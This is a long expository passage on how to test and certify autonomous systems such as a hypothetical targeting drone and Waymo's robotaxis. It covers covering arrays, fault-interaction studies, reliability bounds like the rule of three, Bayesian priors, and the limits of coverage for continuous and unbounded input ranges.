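Designed experiments of this kind estimate average effects. Software testers more often want to know whether any combination makes the program fail, and they can use a looser design. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program with faulty code that runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. One test that meets both conditions will trigger the failure, whatever the other inputs are.

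A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. The four flights in the table form a covering array of strength two, because any two columns contain all four possible pairings, each exactly once. Classical designs called orthogonal arrays require every combination to appear equally often, which is not always possible (NIST training slides, 2019). Covering arrays drop that requirement, so testers can always construct one, and it never has to be larger than the orthogonal array.

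There are C(k, t) ways to choose t factors out of k, and each choice has vᵗ settings, so the array has to cover C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations. For the drone, this is 190 × 16 = 3,040 pairs, 1,140 × 64 = 72,960 triples, and 38,760 × 4,096 ≈ 159 million combinations of six.

Testers need far fewer flights than that, because each flight sets all 20 factors at once. One flight in fog, over snow, with a scratched lens and three decoys tests fog with snow, fog with the lens, snow with decoys, and so on through all 190 pairs. It also tests 1,140 triples and 38,760 combinations of six. If no two flights repeated a combination, vᵗ flights would be enough, which is 16 for pairs and 4,096 for sixes, but in practice some repetition is unavoidable.

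Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, give an upper limit on the number of tests, which follows from a short argument about random ones. A randomly chosen test misses a given combination of t levels with probability 1 − 1/vᵗ, so N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. Multiplying this by the number of combinations gives the average number left untested. Once that average is below one, at least one set of N tests must miss nothing. Solving for N gives:

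N = ln(C(k, t) × vᵗ) / ln(vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1))

For the drone, this guarantees that 712 tests can cover all triples and 3,585 can cover all combinations of four. Cleverer constructions often need fewer tests. *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter published by IGI Global, reports that 45 tests can cover all pairs of 20 five-level factors, so 45 are also enough for the drone's 20 four-level factors. Sarkar and Colbourn built an array of 57,864 tests that covers every combination of six among 39 four-level factors. Deleting 19 of its columns leaves an array that covers every combination of six for the drone.

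| Factors combined | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Fewest tests conceivable | Tests known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | 190 | 16 | 45 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 1,140 | 64 | 712 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 4,845 | 256 | 3,585 |
| 6 | 158,760,960 | 38,760 | 4,096 | 57,864 |

The number of tests also grows much more slowly than the number of possible combinations when factors are divided into more levels. Twenty factors with six levels each have about 3.7 quadrillion combinations, but NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 6,015 tests that covers every combination of levels for any four factors.

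A simulator doing 1,000 runs a second would finish the 57,864 tests in under a minute. At ten real flights a day, they would take almost 16 years, while the 45 flights for pairs would take less than a week. After all 57,864 tests, testers could truthfully report 100% coverage of six-factor combinations, but they would have tried only about one in 19 million of the drone's full combinations. Which figure matters more depends on how many factors must combine to make the system fail.

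### How many factors does a failure need?

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and processing scientific data. A single input value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Testing all pairs of values would have triggered 93%, and testing all triples 98%.

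They compared this with earlier studies of quite different software. One covered 15 years of medical device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws that the researchers could analyse, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In another study, of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

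The closest of their cases to an autonomous system is the Remote Agent, which planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs that stopped the planner from producing a correct plan or any plan at all, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The researchers did not test larger combinations, so the study doesn't show how many factors had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs.

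NIST researchers have continued the work, and NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that the failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei consider testing only pairs insufficient for mission-critical software, because it may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. It calls this "effectively exhaustive" but says it can't guarantee finding every defect.

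The pattern holds across very different programs, but the records are biased. Of the 342 medical recalls that involved software, only 109 contained enough information to work out how many conditions the failure needed. A failure that needs eight conditions is rare and hard to reproduce, so it is more likely than a simple one to be among the other 233, or never to be reported. According to the 2004 study, covering arrays may also work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and they suit variables with a few distinct values. Both limits apply to the drone. For a continuous variable such as fog, testers have to divide the range into classes and assume that if the system works at one value in a class, it works at all of them.

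### Small changes and learned perception

The failures in these studies came from programs that people had written as explicit instructions, which may partly explain why so few factors were involved. For example, pressure and perhaps one or two other variables are enough to trigger a mistake in the lines that follow "if pressure is below 10". A trained image classifier has no such conditions. It calculates its answer from all the pixels together, and fog, dust, snow and camouflage all change many of them at once. The software records therefore don't establish that six factors are enough for the drone's camera.

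A failure that involves many factors can still be easy to find if it occurs in a large enough share of the state space. Suppose the drone misses a tank whenever at least eight of the 20 factors are at their worst level, whichever eight they are. No combination of six would cause a miss by itself. But if each factor is at its worst level in a quarter of the tests, about one test in ten will have eight or more at their worst, and the drone would miss thousands of times in the 57,864-test array. Suppose instead that the drone attacks a tractor only when ten particular factors are each at one particular level. Those ten settings occur together in about one of every million combinations, so the same array would have only about a 5% chance of including them.

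A system's performance can also change suddenly between neighbouring inputs. The Department of Defense notes that coverage is harder to achieve when performance is sensitive to small changes in conditions, and Sparrow and colleagues expect "highly nonlinear responses to changes in inputs" from advanced autonomous systems. Suppose the drone recognises tanks when the sun is 5° or 30° above the horizon, but fails between 11° and 13°, when the shadow of the gun barrel falls across the hull and breaks up the outline. The table of factors has no level between 5° and 30°, so testers could run all 1.1 trillion combinations and never see the failure.

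Testers could improve their chances of finding the gap by choosing a new sun height at random from the band for each test, instead of always using 5°. In a band from 0° to 15°, each test would then have about a 13% chance of landing in the 2° gap. This helps with a gap that wide but does little for one a hundredth as wide, and testers can't tell beforehand how wide the gaps are. With learned perception, a pass is therefore good evidence about the condition tested but much weaker evidence about nearby conditions.

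### Can designed experiments give adequate coverage?

Sparrow and colleagues argued in 2018 that the state space of an advanced autonomous system is too large to test exhaustively, and too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. They did not think random sampling would solve the problem either. To draw a representative sample, testers would have to know how often each condition will occur, and they are unlikely to know this even when no enemy is trying to change those frequencies.

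Sparrow and colleagues write that, for many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy and which are hard. They contrast this with Doppler radar, which detects objects by their movement. Engineers therefore know that it should find fast vehicles easily, that slow vehicles will force a choice between missed detections and false alarms, and that a stationary vehicle may be impossible to tell from some backgrounds. A tester who knows this can run most of the trials on the difficult cases.

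Seven years later, the Department's guidebook included designed experiments in one of its three overarching methods. Defence regulations require these scientific test techniques, and the guidebook calls adequate coverage the most important challenge they can address. For simulations with very many variables, it suggests dividing the state space or doing more runs. Testers can also fit simpler statistical models to the simulator's results and examine where those models predict badly.

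Sparrow and colleagues are right about guarantees, because a designed experiment supports conclusions about untested conditions only under certain assumptions, such as that variables interact weakly or that results change smoothly between tested levels. The dust and shadow examples show how each assumption can fail. If one does, more runs of the same design would only make the estimates for the wrong model more precise.

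The guidebook is right that planning lets testers cover many more combinations with a limited number of flights. If the drone's testers start from one standard set of conditions and change a single factor at a time, they need 61 flights to try every level, and those flights cover 1,330 of the 3,040 pairs, or 44%. The covering array tests all 3,040 pairs in 45 flights, 16 fewer, though neither programme can guarantee anything about untested conditions.

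The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. The guidebook says that no single method can provide enough evidence, and the 2018 paper accepts ordinary testing for systems with few inputs, such as anti-lock brakes. The paper mainly recommends that testers stop treating the machine as a black box. They should search the state space for trouble spots and record what happens inside the machine, so they can tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. In the four-flight example, recorded camera images would have shown glare on the dust, so the testers would not have blamed the lens.

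### The San Francisco power cut

Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopping at junctions, some in the middle.

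According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they could ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and says that they had worked in smaller outages.

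In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area during those 11 hours. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

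A queue can produce this kind of sudden change without a fault in any car. Suppose ten remote workers are free to answer requests, and each request takes one minute. The workers can keep up with nine requests a minute, but if 15 arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. Any queue grows like this once requests arrive faster than people can answer them.

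The videos and the city's emergency managers confirm that cars stalled, and Waymo's staff repeated the backlog explanation at a city hearing. But the backlog figures come only from Waymo, and the city disputes the timing. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's emergency services hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Carroll also said that city crews had to move many of the stalled cars, whereas Waymo mentioned only two in its filing that emergency workers moved by hand.

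If the company's explanation is right, the failure needed only a few factors: dark signals over a wide area, many cars on the road, and too few workers to answer the cars' requests. That fits the pattern in the software records. But a covering array would have included this combination only if testers had listed the number of simultaneous requests as a factor and given it a high enough level. Even a thousand trials of one car at one dark junction, run on different days, would have gone well, because a worker would have been free to answer each request.

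Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the company's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at traffic lights that have lost power. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check during large outages, when traffic is least orderly. Testers now have to establish how well the cars handle these junctions without that check.

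## How many trials would show that a serious failure is rare?

Testers who can't try every combination can still estimate how often a system fails. They run many trials under conditions like those of real use, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. The number of trials they need depends on how rare the failure has to be, not on how many combinations are possible.

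### The rule of three

Suppose the drone attacks the wrong object in a fraction p of its missions, and treat each mission as an independent trial with the same p. The chance of n missions without a wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05  
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

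Showing that the drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than one mission in 1,000 takes 2,995 missions without that error, or 300 days at ten live missions a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million such missions, or some 820 years at the same pace. A simulator doing 1,000 runs a second would finish 3 million runs in 50 minutes, but it would only measure how often the simulated drone fails in the simulated world.

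The 95% means that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or worse, at most 5% of such test programmes would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that the drone meets the requirement. A drone twice as good as required, which attacks the wrong object once in 2,000 missions, would probably fail the same test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 missions without a mistake.

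A test plan can allow for some failures, at the price of more trials:

| Failures observed | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in a million | Years for the latter at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3.0 million | 820 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 4.7 million | 1,300 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 6.3 million | 1,720 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 7.8 million | 2,120 |

Allowing one failure raises the required number of missions by almost 60%, from 2,995 to 4,740. Testers also have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If they plan for 2,995 missions without a failure, see one, and only then extend the test to 4,740, a drone with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

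### Aircraft computers and self-driving cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft control software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low would take about three times as long, even if no failures occurred.

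Butler and Finelli also examined whether programmers could shorten testing by removing bugs one at a time, measuring how much the failure rate falls, and extrapolating the trend. In one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Testing can be much faster for systems that act infrequently. If a system handles one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A flight computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

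Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software reliability researchers in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They called such targets "ultra-high reliability". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) uses the term again for self-driving cars. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". Engineers may be able to build a system that reliable, but they cannot show that it is by running it and waiting to see whether it fails.

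The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, so a self-driving fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation for reported injuries gives only 3.9 million miles.

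The 275 million figure is a minimum. It assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk, that the cars never change, and that nobody dies during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as fixed and exactly known, though it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, not just as safe, would take far more driving: if they were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles.

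*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper proposing a different method, criticises RAND's model and two similar ones for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula above. It matters little for the results in the billions of miles, because those calculations involve dozens of expected deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be a reasonable approximation.

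### What Waymo's mileage establishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, almost exactly RAND's minimum. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using the methods of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered its first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for humans, or 82% fewer. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which works out to about three crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58.

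With three failures, the multiplier is 7.75 instead of 3, so the true rate is below 7.75 / 271.3, or 0.029 per million miles, at 95% confidence. That is well below the human figure of 0.21. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, so its count may miss a few, but it would have to miss dozens to close the gap.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, used federal crash reports to make its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The researchers first had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. They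 could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

These comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the surface streets of a few American cities. Some of the gap may arise because empty cars have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the fleet's miles in California now carry no passenger. But the fleet also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and Waymo's airbags fire even when the car is empty. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

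Waymo's record doesn't settle RAND's question. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven little, and its cities get hardly any snow. Kalra and Paddock also asked specifically whether a company could demonstrate safety by test-driving before it sold rides to the public. Waymo collected its evidence by operating without drivers, so somebody had to decide the cars were safe enough before most of it existed.

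### When test conditions differ from real ones

The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Human rates also vary by city. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so shifting miles from one city to the other would change the average rate even if nobody drove differently.

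A failure rate therefore belongs to a particular operational profile, the mix of conditions in which the system works. Suppose the drone attacks the wrong object once in 10,000 missions in easy conditions, such as open ground in clear weather, and once in 20 in hard ones, such as a village in dust and low sun. If 1% of the test missions are hard, the rate that testers measure will be about:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06%

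If 30% of the real missions are hard, the actual rate will be:

0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.30 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5%

The drone fails 25 times as often in use as in testing, even though the software is the same and the arithmetic is correct. A confidence bound calculated from the tests does not protect against this. There is a 55% chance that 1,000 such test missions would produce no failures. The testers could then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3% under test conditions, while the rate in the field would be five times that limit.

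Testers can do better by measuring easy and hard conditions separately and weighting the results by how common each condition is. If h is the share of hard missions, the overall failure rate is 0.0001(1 − h) + 0.05h. The drone meets a limit of one in 1,000 only if h is below about 1.8%. The decision to approve it then depends almost entirely on a forecast of where and when commanders will use it, and more test flights cannot provide that forecast. Testers who over-sample hard conditions also need to know how often those conditions occur in real use, so that they can correct for the extra hard cases.

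This makes it a serious problem that, as Sparrow and colleagues warn, these frequencies are probably unknown even without an enemy. They say a sample would have to represent the machine's own status as well as the environment and the mission. The drone's status depends partly on its own choices. It picks its route, and the route determines what its camera sees, so a new route planner could change the profile even if the weather and terrain stayed the same. Sparrow and colleagues add that if a machine goes on learning in the field, it is difficult even to predict which states it could reach.

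Self-driving cars are easier to evaluate by comparison. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and public agencies estimate that mileage and record crashes. A company can also test its cars with safety drivers on the same streets before it removes the drivers. But Waymo can adjust its benchmark only for the parts of a city where its cars drive, not for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

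Testers of military systems have no equivalent supply of ordinary miles. Years can pass between conflicts, and the next one may take place in different terrain against different equipment. Nobody keeps a count of comparable missions by human pilots and of every mistaken attack in them, so testers cannot calculate a benchmark. They also cannot run live trials among real civilians, and after a real strike it may be unclear who was in the vehicle. The enemy also has a reason to change the profile. If its soldiers learn that a tractor under a camouflage net draws the drone's fire, they can put nets on tractors, and a condition that made up 1% of missions in one month could make up 30% in the next.

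### Combining trials with earlier evidence

Evaluators rarely start with no evidence about how often a system fails. Sparrow and colleagues point out that militaries already field explosives with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a million, or even ten million. No one could test such limits to statistical significance, so militaries rely on analysis instead. Bayesian statistics can combine this kind of evidence with trial results. Before the trials, the evaluator assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the evaluator updates them as results come in.

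Choosing the prior is difficult. When failures are rare or absent, the trials contain little information, so the answer can depend mostly on the prior. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience may also imply beliefs that the evaluator never held and couldn't defend. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The evaluator states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal." Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

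In their main example the claim is that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, so p is RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The design goal, ε, is 100 times safer. If θ is the prior confidence that the cars meet the goal, then after n miles without a death the lowest justifiable confidence in the claim is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior puts all of the remaining doubt on a rate just above p, because a car with that rate is more likely than any other unacceptable car to produce a clean record. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, are enough for 95% confidence when θ is 90%, but 476 million are needed when θ is 10%.

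Putting other values of θ into the formula shows how much of the work the prior does:

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | none |

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An evaluator who starts at 90% confidence already has odds of 9 to 1, so 69 million miles of driving only has to roughly double them. An evaluator who starts at 50% has even odds, so all the evidence must come from the driving, and the required mileage is almost the same as RAND's. The starting confidence is visible in the formula, so a critic can change it. But an evaluator who claims the lower mileage has to justify 90% confidence in an extremely ambitious goal before the trials begin.

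Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulations, from the record of similar systems, and from verifying simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. A simple device that brings a car to a safe stop may deserve a strong prior. There is less reason for a strong prior about the drone's ability to tell a tank from a tractor, because there is little record of similar systems in similar wars. If the prior comes from a simulator that draws dust as a harmless grey haze, the evaluator will trust the drone in the dusty conditions where it fails.

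With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase comes from Zhao and colleagues' assumption that the best achievable rate is one death in 10¹⁵ miles. This assumption hardly matters if there have been no deaths, but after one death, the least favourable prior is one in which an acceptable car has that rate. A death would then be almost impossible for an acceptable car, so observing one is strong evidence that the car is not acceptable.

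*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that the detail in the failure log can matter just as much. It analyses a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the evaluator assumes only that the total failure rate cannot be below some tiny floor. An acceptable monitor might then make all its errors by missing dangers and never raise a false alarm. Under that prior, one false alarm proves that the monitor is unacceptable, and no number of later successes can restore confidence.

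If the log records only that "a failure" occurred, the same evaluator calculates a finite number of extra trials and may eventually approve the monitor. Poorer data lead to a more favourable conclusion, even though the method was designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad show that confidence can recover if the evaluator can justify a separate floor for each type of failure. The drone's testers would need to justify one floor for missed tanks and another for attacks on tractors, and to log the two types separately.

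None of these priors corrects for a wrong operational profile, because the formulas still treat each mile or mission as a draw from the conditions of real use.

### Shared failures and software updates

They also treat the trials as independent. Suppose a test team flies 100 drones a day for 30 days and records 3,000 clean missions. If the day's weather and light largely determine whether the drones' shared software works, the team has effectively run 30 trials, one per day. Thirty clean trials show only that fewer than about one day in ten is bad, whereas 3,000 independent ones would have put the failure rate below one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by treating the chance that one failure immediately follows another as a separate unknown.

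The same average failure rate can also describe different patterns of failure, depending on whether systems fail independently or together. If 1,000 drones each fly one mission a day and attack the wrong object in an average of one mission in 1,000, independent failures would cause about one wrong attack a day. If the drones all fail together in some rare condition, there may be no wrong attacks for years and then 1,000 in one day. To show that such days occur less than once in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 days without one, however many drones flew each day.

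Software updates break the assumption that the system stays the same. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 69 weeks to cover RAND's 275 million miles, and its developers are unlikely to go that long without changing the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison. The pooled figure describes the service over its history, so it is weaker evidence about the latest release.

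Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's record can carry over to a new one. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles without a death and its engineers then update it. The new version needs no further miles if they are certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if they are 99% confident, and about 170 million if they are 80% confident. The last figure is more than twice what the original version needed, even though the engineers now have more evidence. This is because the calculation for the original car assumed 90% prior confidence that it was 100 times safer than a human driver, while for the new version the engineers claim only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

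The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. The equivalent change for the drone would be new software or a new theatre of war. If engineers retrain it to ignore milk tankers, its earlier missions count as evidence for the new version only to the extent that the engineers can show the retraining didn't make it worse at recognising something else.

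## What happens when a variable's range has no known limit?

Every calculation so far has assumed that testers know the range of each variable. The drone's table of factors stops at ten decoys, but an enemy could put out 11, or 200, or a kind of decoy that no tester has seen. People use words like "infinite" and "unbounded" for several different situations, and only some of them put full coverage out of reach in principle:

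| Kind of range | Drone example | Can a finite set of tests cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large but finite | 20 factors at four levels each | Yes, though perhaps at an impossible cost |
| Continuous, with known ends | Wind from 0 to 15 m/s | Yes, if behaviour changes at a limited rate |
| Any number of objects | Vehicles in the square | Only if the objects follow known rules |
| Changing, with no known ends | Ways to disguise a tank | No, because coverage has no fixed meaning |

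When a range is large but finite, testers can at least calculate what fraction of the possible combinations they have covered. A million different tests, for example, would cover roughly one in every 1.1 million of the drone's 1.1 trillion combinations.

### Continuous variables with known ends

Wind speed can take infinitely many values between 0 and 15 m/s, but testers don't have to try them all if the drone's behaviour changes gradually. Suppose the drone must turn before it reaches the edge of its search square, and testers use a simulator to measure how many metres it has to spare. Suppose they also know that, with everything else held constant, a 1 m/s change in wind speed never changes this margin by more than 4 metres. They divide the range into ten steps of 1.5 m/s and test the middle of each. Every wind speed in the range is then within 0.75 m/s of a tested one, so its margin can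 be at most 3 metres smaller than the margin measured in that test. If the drone has more than 3 metres to spare in all ten tests, it stays inside the square at every wind speed in the range.

A function with this kind of limit on its rate of change is called Lipschitz continuous. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers use the limit to extend a result from one tested point to the whole grid cell around it. If the system has no randomness, the guarantee is absolute, so it has no confidence level.

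Testing time rises steeply with the number of variables. If each of six variables is divided into ten steps, there are a million combinations to test, which a simulator doing 1,000 runs a second would finish in about 17 minutes. With 12 variables there are a trillion, which would take about 32 years. If all 12 ranges then double and the steps stay the same size, the number of tests grows by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, and the simulator needs about 130,000 years.

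Each extra variable also uses up some of the margin. If each of six variables could reduce the margin by up to 3 metres between tested points, the drone would need a margin of more than 18 metres in every test. To reduce the required margin to 3 metres, testers would need 60 steps per variable, or about 47 billion tests.

Random testing is less efficient than testing each cell of a grid once, because some cells get several tests before others get any. *A Variance-Based Analysis of Sample Complexity for Grid Coverage* (2025) shows that the number of random tests needed to hit every cell grows faster than the number of cells. For a million cells, it takes about 17 million random tests to be 95% confident that every cell has been tested.

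Cleverer analysis of the results can't always avoid this growth. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied the task of simulating a system from many random starting points and mapping every state it could reach by a given time. They proved that the number of samples required grows roughly as

(e^(LT) × R / r)ⁿ

where n is the number of variables that describe the system's state, R is the size of the starting region, r is the accuracy of the map, T is the length of the run and L limits how fast small differences can grow. For the hardest systems that fit their assumptions, no method of analysing independent random samples can escape this growth. Doubling R with 12 variables again multiplies the work by 4,096. Time has the same effect. If small differences can double every minute, each extra minute of flight also multiplies the work by 4,096,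 and the drone flies for 30 minutes.

These are worst cases, and many machines do better. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), a follow-up, points out that L doesn't distinguish a system that amplifies differences from one that damps them. When a system damps differences, its set of reachable states shrinks, and mapping that set should get easier as the run gets longer. The drone's autopilot probably damps differences, since it corrects for each gust, but its choice of route probably doesn't, because a single gust can change the whole flight.

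If a stronger wind can only reduce the drone's margin, one test at 15 m/s covers every weaker wind. Samari and colleagues discuss a related kind of ordering, called monotonicity, which can reduce the data that engineers need. Testers have little reason to expect such ordering in learned perception. In the earlier screening example, snow helped the drone recognise a tank with a warm engine but made it worse at recognising one with a cold engine.

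### When the rate of change has no useful limit

A grid of test points, however fine, guarantees nothing between those points unless the rate of change is limited. For example, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) considers programs that predict how a simulated world will behave. It derives a certificate that uses sampled checks to rule out large prediction errors, provided that both the program and the world change at a limited rate. A wall breaks that condition because movement stops abruptly on contact, so the certificate can't rule out a program that has left out the wall.

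The drone's decision to attack is also abrupt, because the match between the camera image and the learned pattern is either close enough or not. Testers could instead examine the match score, which may change smoothly, but a limit on its rate of change is useful only if it is low enough. If the score can change 100 times faster than testers had assumed, each variable needs 100 times as many steps. With six variables, this increases the number of tests from a million to a million trillion.

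Testers also can't infer the limit from their results. The steepest change they observe between neighbouring tests is only a lower bound, because a steeper one may lie between points they didn't try. They need facts from outside the tests, such as the drone's mass and engine power, which restrict how quickly it can change course. No similar limit is known for how quickly a learned classifier's answer can change as dust thickens.

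### Scenes with any number of objects

If five numbers describe each civilian vehicle and each number is tested at ten values, one vehicle requires 100,000 tests, two require 10 billion, and each additional vehicle multiplies the total by 100,000. There is no obvious number of vehicles at which to stop. Elimelech and colleagues note that most tools that search for failures by optimisation require a fixed number of variables, each within a set range, so they don't naturally handle scenes where the number of vehicles is open-ended.

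If testers know how often each number of vehicles occurs (the operational profile), they can stop at a chosen number and report what they left out. For example, they might test up to 50 vehicles and report that 99% of squares contain no more than that. Coverage is then meaningful again, but it depends on the operational profile.

Even an unlimited number of objects can be easy to handle if they all follow known rules. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) gives the example of a robot swarm of unknown size attacking a position defended by a cannon. The robots must pass through one of two waypoints, A or B. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse while it fires at robots in the other.

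Their software works backwards from the unwanted outcome, a robot at the target. It finds the situations that could lead there in one step, then the situations that could lead to those, and so on. It describes each situation with a logical formula such as "at least one robot is at B", which covers every swarm size, so it doesn't need to test each size separately. The search ends when it reaches a possible starting situation, which means the defence can fail, or when it finds no new situations, which means the defence is safe against any number of robots. In the example, blocking A and firing at B works if each shot destroys every robot at B. If a shot is only guaranteed to hit one, two robots that move to B together may get through.

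Other researchers look for a cutoff, a number of objects for which the verification result also holds for all larger numbers. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a procedure for finding a cutoff in one class of systems, although no procedure always solves the general problem. According to *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020), a cutoff exists for any given system and safety property of the type it covers, but the cutoff may be too large to use in practice.

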